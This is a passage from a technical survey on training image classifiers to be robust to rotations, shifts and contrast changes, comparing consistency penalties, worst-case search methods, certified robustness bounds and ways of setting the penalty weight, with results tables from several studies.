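| MNIST, rotation | 93.6 / 58.3 | 95.2 / 66.0 | 95.1 / 65.4 | 93.5 / 29.1 | 94.5 / 71.9 | 92.3 / 48.7 | 93.2 / 39.3 |
| MNIST, contrast | 95.4 / 37.5 | 96.8 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 41.3 | 97.9 / 26.3 | 88.4 / 40.3 | 87.2 / 28.4 | 97.7 / 20.0 |
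| CIFAR-10, texture | 76.5 / 94.1 | 79.1 / 100 | 79.4 / 100 | 76.8 / 94.2 | 75.6 / 96.7 | 76.8 / 93.4 | 77.3 / 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 49.0 / 54.6 | 50.7 / 40.7 | 51.1 / 55.2 | 47.0 / 55.7 | 46.6 / 55.5 | 49.4 / 55.7 | 47.7 / 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 77.7 / 67.5 | 83.1 / 69.8 | 83.4 / 71.3 | 80.7 / 53.6 | 79.5 / 73.0 | 82.8 / 74.6 | 80.8 / 66.6 |

Squared distance had the best worst-case accuracy in all three CIFAR-10 tests and was within half a point of the best on MNIST. It beat training without a penalty on both measures in nearly every test, and Wang and colleagues recommend it for this consistency. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 86.3% without a penalty to 82.0% with squared distance for texture, and from 81.1% to 78.1% for rotation, but it rose for contrast.

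KL divergence gave inconsistent results. On MNIST texture, its natural and worst-case accuracy both averaged 68.7% over three runs, with a spread of 41 points. These figures are consistent with two runs near 99% and one near 10%, which is chance level, so one run probably collapsed to a constant output. KL also did worse than no penalty on MNIST contrast. However, it had the highest invariance score on MNIST rotation, where Wang and colleagues rated it best overall.

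An invariant network can get a low invariance score, because the score depends on outputs keeping individual images apart, which a classifier doesn't need to do. For example, a network that gave exactly the same output for every 3, at every angle, would be invariant in the sense used here, but its nearest neighbours would be arbitrary, so it could score badly. This may partly explain why the discriminator has low scores on MNIST despite worst-case accuracy of 93% or more.

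All the main results apply the measure to logits. Wang and colleagues also tried the softmax probabilities and an earlier layer, and both did substantially worse. The first version of their work, *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), argues for the squared ℓ2 distance between logits on practical grounds, because a penalty on logits has a stronger effect on the weights during training and the squared distance is smooth everywhere, whereas ℓ1 has a kink at zero. Their theory supports ℓ1 instead. Under several assumptions, they bound the worst-case error by the ordinary training error, plus the ℓ1 change in output at the highest-loss transformation, plus a term for the limited amount of data. But the bound sums the change over all training images rather than averaging it, and is informative only when that total is below one, so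 it is a weak reason for choosing any particular measure.

Yang and colleagues had a different preference. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts. The table shows their results, in per cent and averaged over five runs, for penalties added to the ordinary loss.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 worst-case | SVHN natural | SVHN worst-case |
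|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 90.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
| KL-C | 89.6 | 76.2 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Squared distance | 88.3 | 75.5 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| ALP | 88.8 | 75.4 | 96.4 | 92.0 |

KL had the highest worst-case accuracy on both datasets, though its lead on SVHN was only a tenth of a point. The problem in the two-label example had little effect here. KL and squared distance, which ignore the label when selecting x′, did at least as well on worst-case accuracy as KL-C and ALP, which use it. One possible reason is that a network late in training is already confident about most of its training images, so an original at 0.60 with a copy at 0.97 is rare.

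Yang and colleagues suggest that KL does better because it is never smaller than the squared distance between probabilities and is therefore stricter. The inequality is correct, and the example agrees with it (0.388 against 0.274). However, they apply their squared-distance penalty to logits, and KL can be smaller than the squared distance between logits, as it is in the example (0.388 against 4.71). They also tuned the penalty weight, so a larger measure has no automatic advantage.

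The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement:

- Yang and colleagues picked the worst of ten random transformations at each step, while Wang and colleagues used one fixed transformation, often an extreme one.
- Wang and colleagues put the original first in the KL divergence, which is the order that penalises a confident copy more heavily.
- Wang and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 1. *SORA* uses a weight of 6 for the KL penalty in TRADES on CIFAR-10, so some of their KL penalties may have been too weak.

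Their CIFAR-10 rotation results also varied a lot between runs. The KL results varied by 4.5 points, as much as the gap between KL and squared distance. The choice of measure mattered less than having a penalty at all. When Yang and colleagues added each penalty to the worst-case loss on CIFAR-10, KL reached 77.5% and squared distance 77.1%, compared with 71.2% for adversarial training alone. KL with a worst-case search is a reasonable first choice for small rotations, and squared distance on logits is safer when training is unstable or uses fixed pairs.

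### How adversarial logit pairing lost its claimed robustness

ALP began as a defence against small changes to pixels. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported that it raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 1.5% to 27.9%. The attack used the gradient of the loss to adjust the pixels repeatedly until the network gave a chosen wrong label.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack needed more steps because training had made the loss bumpier around each image. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their own figures came from different, unreleased models.

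Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found more mixed results in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Against their strongest attack, a network trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 88.2% and 7.3% for adversarial training. Two related methods that need less computation did much worse. The accuracy of one of them, logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, fell on MNIST from 70.6% under the default attack to 5.0% under the strongest attack.

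ALP may work partly through the same squeezing. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that it acts partly by regularising the logits themselves. Halving every logit in the dog example would cut the largest squared distance from 4.71 to 1.18 and lower the 0.97 to 0.85 without changing any answer. A falling penalty on logits therefore doesn't prove that classification has improved.

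This history is less damaging for rotations and shifts. An attack on pixels has to search through many thousands of numbers and depends on gradients, which can be unreliable when the loss is bumpy. A rotation with two shifts has only three numbers, so a tester can try a dense grid. When Yang and colleagues increased the grid from 775 to 7,500 versions of each image, the worst-case accuracy of one ALP network on CIFAR-10 fell only from 75.9% to 74.6%. The warning still applies to sets that nobody can list, such as the outputs of a learned transformation with a long code or all the ways to reword a prompt, because a small measured change there may only mean that the search was weak.

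### Newer measures

Later work on pixel noise uses different measures. *RegMix* (2025) uses KL divergence in both directions, so the order of the two outputs does not matter. *D2R* (2025) combines KL divergence for subtle differences in probability with squared error for the overall deviation.

Pang and colleagues replace KL with squared error on probabilities, and also question whether the output should stay constant at all, since the true label probabilities may change within the set, as with the rotated 6. They measure this change by

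C = E [ max D(p(y | X), p(y | x′)) ]

where p(y | x) is the true probability of label y for input x, and D is any true distance. They prove that the worst-case error measured against the original's label probabilities differs by at most C from the worst-case error measured against the correct probabilities at x′. In a small artificial problem where C was about 0.12, training that pushed the first error below this value made the second one rise. For a strictly label-preserving transformation C is zero and the objection disappears.

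Another recent approach compares the evidence behind an answer instead of the answer itself. A network may call a motorcycle a motorcycle both before and after the picture is shifted, but rely on the wheels the first time and on the road the second. None of the penalties above would detect this if the scores stayed the same. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, therefore penalise changes in the attribution map, which marks the parts of an image that support the prediction. The map should move with the image, so the condition is equivariance:

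A(t(X), y) ≈ t(A(X, y))

where A is the attribution map for label y and t is the transformation. To find the map, a program divides the image into 16 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing those that best support the network's answer. It stops when the selected regions alone give that answer a score of 0.7. Training then rewards the network if the corresponding regions of the transformed image come first in the same order. It uses one random transformation, not the worst one, and skips images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

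On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised the overlap between the maps of an image and its mirror image from 0.14 to 0.27 on a scale where higher is better, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on cropped, rotated, warped and rescaled images rose by only 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, whose accuracy on rotated images fell slightly. More consistent maps may help someone who has to trust or inspect the model, but these results give little reason to use this method in place of a penalty on the output when the aim is worst-case accuracy.

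## Searching for the worst transformation

The worst-case penalty depends on the largest change in output over the transformation set, so each training step has to search for it. For small rotations and shifts, the search covers the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Trying one combination takes one forward pass, which is one run of the network on the transformed image. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

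### Five procedures and what they cost

A full grid search tries every combination of fixed values. Yang and colleagues use 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. Shifts go up to 3 pixels and rotations up to 30 degrees in either direction, so neighbouring grid points are 1.5 pixels or 2 degrees apart. They run the network on all 775 versions and keep the worst.

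The "worst of k" method draws k random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss or the largest change in output. With k = 1, it always keeps the only draw, so the worst-case penalty becomes an average penalty.

Gradient search starts from one random combination of angle and shift. It computes how small changes to either would affect the loss, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If a step leaves the permitted range, the search moves back to the nearest permitted value, which is called projection.

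Using only the two extremes of the range, such as the upright image and the image at 60 degrees, requires the least computation of any alternative to a random draw.

| Procedure | Transformed versions per image | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 775 | 775 forward passes |
| Worst of k | k | k forward passes |
| Gradient search, n steps | One, moved n times | n forward and n backward passes |
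| Single random draw | 1 | None |
| Two extremes | 1, always the same | None |

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Searching a full grid would take 775 forward passes and one backward pass. If forward and backward passes take equal time, that is 388 times the work, and a one-day training run would take more than a year. Worst of 10 needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training.

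### Why gradient search misses the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues compared these searches on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. Their gradient search took 200 steps, each one hundredth of the permitted range. The table gives the percentage accuracy under each search, where lower accuracy means a stronger search. The "augmented" networks were trained on random rotations and shifts from the same range.

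| Network | Untransformed | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

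On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random draw. Ten random draws did far better than either, with a small fraction of the computation the gradient search needed.

Engstrom and colleagues explain this by plotting the loss against the angle and the shift. The plots have many peaks, most of them low, and gradient search climbs whichever peak is nearest to its starting point. Suppose the loss on a dog photograph has peaks at −22, 4 and 17 degrees, and only the one at −22 is high enough to change the model's prediction. Gradient search that starts at 10 degrees will end at 4 or 17. A grid search with a point every 2 degrees will test −22 regardless of the other peaks. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

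Gradient search works much better on pixel noise, because searches from different starting points tend to reach local maxima with similar loss. On MNIST, training against pixel noise made the model less robust to rotations and shifts, lowering grid accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%.

The search has to cover combinations of rotation and shift. When each image was given the worst transformation found in a grid search, the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone, and 2.8% with both combined. For most images, only a few combinations caused misclassification, but for a sizeable minority, at least a fifth of the grid did.

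Even a crude search helped in training. Training on the worst of 10 draws raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2%, compared with 58.9% for random augmentation. On ImageNet, grid accuracy reached 52.8%, compared with 32.9%, and natural accuracy stayed at 76.1%, while random augmentation lowered it by ten points. Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each test image and return the most common answer. Combining this voting with worst-of-10 training over a slightly wider range reached 82% on CIFAR-10.

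### How many random draws are enough

If a share q of the transformations fools the model, the chance that k independent draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Share that fools the model | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| One in 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Yang and colleagues measured how extra draws during training affect worst-case accuracy. With the KL penalty on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 73.4% for one draw, 77.3% for 10 and 77.5% for 20. With adversarial logit pairing, it was 73.2%, 75.9% and 76.8%. Going from 10 draws to 20 added less than a point and roughly tripled the training time.

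The gains level off faster than you would expect from the first row of the table, probably in part because the penalty depends on the size of a change, so a draw can be useful without being the worst one or even fooling the model. On average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the set is worse than the worst of k draws. That fraction is 50% for one draw, 9% for ten and 5% for twenty, so the second ten draws bring the search only slightly closer to the maximum.

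Second, training uses each image many times. Yang and colleagues ran 80,000 steps with 64 images each, which is about 100 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With ten draws per pass, the program tries about 1,000 transformations of each image. It will almost certainly find a weakness that affects one transformation in 100, if the weakness lasts the whole run. A test that makes ten draws once would find it only about one time in ten.

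### Why gradient search can still work in training

Yang and colleagues found that gradient search worked well for training but was a poor test of worst-case accuracy. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on transformations found by gradient search, without penalising changes in output. Its accuracy was 89.9% when tested with gradient search but 69.7% when tested with the grid, so the gradient test alone would have overestimated worst-case accuracy by about 20 points.

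In training with a penalty, however, the same search worked better than worst of 10, raising worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.3% to 78.9% with the KL penalty and from 75.9% to 77.8% with adversarial logit pairing. The two methods used similar amounts of compute, since five gradient steps take five forward and five backward passes.

Testing requires finding the single worst transformation of an image, but a training step only needs a change worth reducing. Each training search also starts from a new random angle and shift, so over 100 passes the starting points cover the whole range of angles and shifts.

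The uphill steps may add something that random draws lack. After a short climb of length ε from a random start, the change in output is approximately

change at the start + ε × slope at the start

Training on the end point therefore penalises both the change at a random transformation and how steeply that change rises there. A narrow peak has steep sides, so this can flatten the peak even if the search never reaches the top. Yang and colleagues used short steps, with sizes of 0.03 for the shifts and 0.3 for the angle. If these are in pixels and degrees, and no step exceeds its nominal size, five steps change each shift by at most 0.15 pixels and the angle by at most 1.5 degrees.

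Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. It also does not explain why gradient search did slightly worse than worst of 10 (69.7% against 71.2%) in adversarial training without a penalty.

### Using only the two extremes

Wang and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that the extreme transformations are the worst case. Their "vertices" assumption (A3) is that the set contains two transformations whose outputs differ at least as much as those of any other pair. For rotations between 0 and 60 degrees, they take these to be 0 and 60. The assumption uses the Wasserstein-1 metric to compare all the outputs under one transformation with all the outputs under another, so the extremes need not be the worst pair for every image.

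The assumption lets Wang and colleagues adapt their worst-case error bound to involve only the two extremes (Lemma 5.2). The average of the training errors at the extremes replaces the ordinary training error, and the ℓ1 change between the extremes replaces the change at the highest-loss transformation. If the assumptions hold, training can reduce both terms without using any angle in between. The adapted bound still sums the change over all training images, so it is as weak as the original.

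The assumption that the largest change occurs between the extremes is doubtful for rotations. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network misclassifies images are scattered across the range. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 at 0 degrees, 0.20 at 30 and 0.85 at 60. The squared change between the extremes is 0.0025, but the largest squared change from the upright picture is 0.49, at 30 degrees. Training can also make the assumption false, because a penalty that makes the outputs at the two extremes more similar may leave an angle in the middle as the new worst case.

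Wang and colleagues claim only that the assumption sometimes holds. In support, they report that training on the extremes with a penalty often beat training on the worst case without one. That comparison changes both the penalty and the choice of transformations. Another test kept the penalty the same, using squared distance in both cases, on a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on images rotated by up to 60 degrees in either direction was 66.5% with the extremes alone and 71.1% when the program chose whichever of five angles gave the highest loss. The network without augmentation scored 45.4%, so most of the gain came without any search.

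### Between the average and the worst case

Random draws mostly produce easy transformations, and the exact worst case may be rare or hard to find. Two methods are designed to find transformations between these extremes.

Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, draw each transformation with a probability proportional to its loss. They start from the fact that the largest loss equals the average loss under a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst transformation. Such a distribution is hard to sample from, so they add a term that smooths it. A suitable amount of smoothing makes the probabilities proportional to the losses.

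In the earlier example, the dog at 0, 10 and 20 degrees has "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, which give losses of 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20. Sampling in proportion to loss picks these pictures 7%, 15% and 79% of the time. The expected loss is 0.99, compared with 0.51 for uniform sampling and 1.20 for the worst case.

The constant depends on the losses of every transformation in the set, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm makes it unnecessary:

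1. Draw a random transformation and compute its loss.
2. Draw another and compute its loss.
3. Switch to the new one with a probability equal to the new loss divided by the old, or always if the new loss is higher.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the current transformation.

Hounie and colleagues repeat steps 2 and 3 only twice, so the search takes three forward passes and no gradients. In the example, after two rounds the search picks the picture at 20 degrees 64% of the time, compared with a target of 79% and 33% under uniform sampling.

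They used the sampler to enforce a limit on the loss over transformed images, with a weight that adjusts during training. At the same limit, sampling by loss gave lower test error than uniform sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). The experiments measured ordinary test error over a broad mix of image changes, so they do not show how well the method protects against the worst rotation.

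Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, change the training objective rather than how transformations are sampled. They ask the model to withstand all but a small share ρ of the transformations. An image's loss is then the smallest number u such that at most a share ρ of its transformations give a loss above u. With 100 equally likely rotations and ρ = 0.05, u is the sixth-highest loss, which ignores the five highest.

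This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk. In the example, this bound is the average of the five highest losses. Training therefore still reduces the losses on transformations that the definition would ignore, but a single extreme loss has only a fifth of the weight. The program draws random transformations, adjusts a threshold until about a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it, and trains the model to reduce the amount by which those losses exceed the threshold.

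Robey and colleagues tested the method on small pixel changes, not rotations. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified 88.6% of images correctly under at least 99% of random changes, compared with 82.9% for the best competing method. Its accuracy on unchanged images was 93.8%, almost the same as with ordinary training. But when an attacker chose the pixel changes, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 50.0% for the best adversarially trained network.

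The theory has a similar limit. In a simple model with two classes, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost by withstanding most changes shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by withstanding all of them does not. This helps when the changes affect thousands of pixels, but not when they consist of one angle and two shifts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim that the method needs no more training data than ordinary learning, but the theorem behind the claim shows this only for some learning problems.

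Ignoring 1% of rotations is reasonable if the angles that occur in use are spread as evenly as those in training. It's riskier under distribution shift. If someone mounts a camera at a fixed tilt of 17 degrees, and 17 degrees is in the ignored 1% for many objects, the model will get those objects wrong every time.

### Searching harder in the test

Any finite search can miss the worst transformation, so the worst-case accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true value. In a test, a miss makes the model look more reliable than it is, whereas in training it wastes part of one step. Testing with the same kind of search used in training is especially risky, because the model may have improved only on the transformations that this search tends to find.

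A weak search can also distort a comparison between models. On ImageNet, the augmented network's accuracy was almost three points higher than the standard network's under the worst-of-10 search, but one and a half points higher under the grid search. On CIFAR-10, the worst-of-10 search overstated the augmented network's accuracy by 21 points.

A strong test is practical because it runs once and needs no backward passes. Trying all 775 transformations in the grid on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 7.75 million forward passes, while the search alone in worst-of-10 training takes about 51 million.

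Yang and colleagues' finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly for adversarial logit pairing, and this was typical. The grid has 10 × 10 × 75 = 7,500 points, with neighbouring angles 0.8 degrees apart instead of 2. Accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 2.5 points across nine combinations of dataset and training method. The finer grid did not change the ranking of the methods on any dataset, and the method with a penalty lost the least accuracy on each. The coarser grid is therefore good enough for comparing methods, though it slightly overstates their robustness.

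A finer grid doesn't help with changes that the search doesn't include. Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty corners of rotated images with either black or a mirror image of the nearby pixels. Networks trained with one filling did much worse when tested with the other.

A program can also place its test points adaptively. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed a global search for the worst combination of transformations. The search has a provable guarantee, needs only the network's outputs, and took a few seconds per image on average for a standard ImageNet network. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, those with more weights tended to be more robust.

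### Certified bounds for rotations

Even if the model makes no errors at the angles on a grid, the angles between them remain unchecked. A certificate is a proof that no angle in a given range changes the model's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how a tool called DeepG builds the proof. As the angle changes, the value of each pixel follows a curve, and the tool encloses this curve between two straight lines:

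1. It computes the pixel's value at a number of sample angles and fits one line below these values and one above.
2. It calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and each line can change as the angle changes.
3. It moves the lines apart until this limit guarantees that the curve cannot cross them between samples.

For example, suppose the curve is 0.10 above the lower line at two samples 2 degrees apart. Every angle between them is within 1 degree of a sample. If the gap can shrink by at most 0.04 per degree, the curve stays above the line between the samples. If it can shrink by 0.15 per degree, the curve could fall 0.05 below the line, so the line has to move down by 0.05.

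A second program then carries these bounds through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a range for each label's score. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. If it fails, the model may still be right at every angle, because the bounds widen as they pass through the layers. Splitting the range of angles into smaller parts tightens the bounds but requires a proof for each part. If the angle and each of the two shifts are split into ten parts, one image needs 1,000 proofs.

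These tools used to be far too slow for training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built a verifier for graphics processors that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones and the first fast enough to use during training. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) reports that computing the pixel bounds alone takes about 0.2 seconds per MNIST image on a graphics processor, compared with 2 seconds for DeepG on ordinary processors. Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's repeated calculations with fixed formulas, which made the computation up to 526 times faster at equivalent precision. They could then certify networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, without having trained them for rotations.

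Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks. It adds random noise to the input many times, takes a vote over the network's answers, and calculates how far the input can change before the vote could change. The guarantee holds only with high probability and applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half of the inputs on a simplified ImageNet. *TSS* (2020) reached a certified accuracy of 97.4% on MNIST, 63.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations within 30 degrees, and 30.4% on the full ImageNet, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

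On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is about 18 points below the accuracy measured by search. The networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of 10 draws kept about 82% accuracy against a grid of rotations alone. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof. Even for rotations below 10 degrees, the highest certified accuracy in a comparison by *GSmooth* (2022) was 70.6%, from the method in *TSS*. DeepG reached 62.5%.

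A certificate also covers only the transformation that its formulas describe. DeepG's formulas describe a flat rotation with bilinear interpolation, but a camera that turns sideways also changes the perspective. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to camera movements for mostly flat scenes such as road signs and runways. Their bounds were up to 7% tighter than earlier ones, and their program ran up to 89% faster.

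Unlike a hard constraint, a certificate covers only one image. Proofs for every photograph in the test set do not cover a user's next photograph, although a fast enough tool could check each new one as it arrives.

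## Training with the penalty and setting its weight

Compared with ordinary training, a step with the worst-case penalty needs a search and one more term in the loss. With the worst of k random transformations as the search, a complete step looks like this:

```
take a batch of n images x with labels y
for each image x in the batch:
    draw k random transformations g1, ..., gk from the search range
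    for each gj:
        change_j = h(f(x), f(gj·x))          (forward passes only)
    x' = the transformed image with the largest change
loss = average over the batch of  ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · h(f(x), f(x'))
weights = weights − α · (gradient of loss with respect to the weights)
```

Yang and colleagues use n = 64 and k = 10, so the search runs the network on 640 transformed images. The update uses 128 images, made up of the 64 originals and the worst version of each. The learning rate α starts at 0.1, and they divide it by ten halfway through training and again at three quarters.

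The update treats x′ as fixed, although different weights might make a different transformation the worst. This is harmless because a very small change in the weights almost never changes which of the ten draws is the worst. The penalty's gradient passes through both f(x) and f(x′), so the update moves the two outputs towards each other.

### Original images, transformed images or both

The step above compares the label with the output on the original image. It could instead use the output on x′, or average the two losses. Neither option takes more compute, because the penalty already needs both outputs. Yang and colleagues call these settings "nat" (original), "rob" (transformed) and "mix" (both). The table gives their accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs with a worst-of-10 search. ALP stands for adversarial logit pairing.

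| Penalty | Images in the ordinary loss | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 worst-case | SVHN natural | SVHN worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Transformed | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| None | Both | 93.4 | 68.1 | 96.6 | 88.8 |
| KL | Original | 90.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 92.3 |
| KL | Transformed | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |
| Squared distance | Original | 88.3 | 75.5 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| Squared distance | Transformed | 90.5 | 77.1 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
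| ALP | Original | 88.8 | 75.4 | 96.4 | 92.0 |
| ALP | Transformed | 90.1 | 75.9 | 96.3 | 92.0 |
| ALP | Both | 91.1 | 75.9 | 96.4 | 92.2 |

Adding the originals lowers worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three points when there is no penalty, but does not lower it with ALP. This is expected, since the closer f(x′) is to f(x), the less it matters which of them the loss compares with the label.

The choice still matters for squared distance on CIFAR-10, where computing the loss on transformed images raises both accuracies by about two points. Using transformed images never lowers worst-case accuracy in the table, so it is a sensible default when every transformation in the range is known to preserve the label. If some might change the label, the original images are safer. A loss on x′ directly trains the network to label an upside-down 6 as a 6, whereas with a loss on x only the penalty encourages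 this error, and a smaller λ limits its effect.

### Choosing the weight

Yang and colleagues trained networks with many values of the penalty weight λ, using both random draws and a worst-of-k search. Worst-case accuracy stayed high over a wide range of weights, and above that of networks without a penalty, but natural accuracy fell as λ grew. Choosing λ by worst-case accuracy alone could therefore lead to a needlessly large weight and lower natural accuracy.

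λ was chosen by its worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised networks because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. This effect is probably small compared with the six points that the KL penalty gained over adversarial training, since the sampling error at 77% accuracy with 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points. But it could account for KL's lead over squared distance, which is only 0.4 points when both use transformed images.

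A sound procedure for CIFAR-10 keeps the test images out of the choice:

1. Set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train on the other 45,000 once for each candidate weight, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10.
3. Run the full grid search on the 5,000 held-out images. Take the smallest weight whose worst-case accuracy is within about half a point of the best, which is roughly the sampling error for 5,000 images.
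4. Measure the chosen network once on the test images.

A good weight for one penalty is a poor guide to the weight for another. For the dog photograph whose probability moved from 0.60 to 0.97, the squared distance between logits was twelve times the KL divergence, so with the same λ that penalty would be twelve times as large. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, argue that λ = 1 is a natural starting point for KL, because the divergence and the usual classification loss have the same unit. They tried weights up to 2 on CIFAR-100 and up to 5 on ImageNet. Accuracy varied little once λ was large enough, though it fell at very large weights, and 1 was among the best values.

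The best weight can also change greatly between tasks, even with the same penalty. Huang, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, penalise the difference between the losses on an image and on one randomly transformed copy:

(√ℓ(f(x), y) − √ℓ(f(x′), y))²

They chose λ on held-out images in four small tests with MNIST digits. In the colour tests, the digit's colour helps predict the label in training but misleads at test time. Label noise in these tests limits a network that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. The table shows held-out accuracy in per cent.

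| Random copies used in training | λ = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours much like the originals | 47.9 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 70.4 |
| Fully random colours | 63.9 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 57.0 |
| Rotations by any angle | 96.2 | 94.0 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Rotations that leave out the test angles | 74.4 | 84.7 | 71.0 | – | – |

The best penalty weight ranges from 1 to 1,000. It is larger when augmentation alone helps less, either because the random copies resemble the originals or because they leave out the test angles.

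The held-out images used for selection apparently had the test colours, since 48% accuracy on a two-label task is what a network that relies on colour would get when colour misleads. Someone who doesn't know how the data will shift cannot make such a set, and can only apply the transformations they expect to ordinary held-out images.

### Setting a tolerance and letting the weight adapt

Instead of fixing λ, one can fix the largest acceptable penalty, a tolerance ε, and adjust λ during training:

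λ ← max(0, λ + η (R − ε))

R is the penalty on the current batch and η is a step size. λ rises when the outputs change by more than the tolerance ε and falls when they change by less, so that the ordinary loss has more influence on training. The rule comes from writing the objective as loss + λ (R − ε), whose derivative with respect to λ is R − ε. The network's weights are updated by gradient descent on this objective, and λ by gradient ascent.

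In an invented run, ε is 0.10, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.

| Step | R | R − ε | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.27 |

If R stayed at 0.04, λ would reach zero after nine more steps. Real training uses a much smaller η, because R varies from batch to batch.

The practical advantage of setting ε is that it directly specifies how the model should behave, while λ only sets the relative weight of two terms. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien compared the two approaches on a small classification task in which the network had to give one label an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as fixed weights and as step sizes for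 adapting the weight. Fifteen step sizes brought the average to within a percentage point of the target, and the five smallest were too slow. No fixed weight came that close; 14 left the average near 50%, and six pushed it to 75% or more. Accuracy was 84% with the adaptive weight and 74% with the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer sweep might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each extra value requires another training run. Adapting the weight added about 5% to the running time here and under 2% in a larger test.

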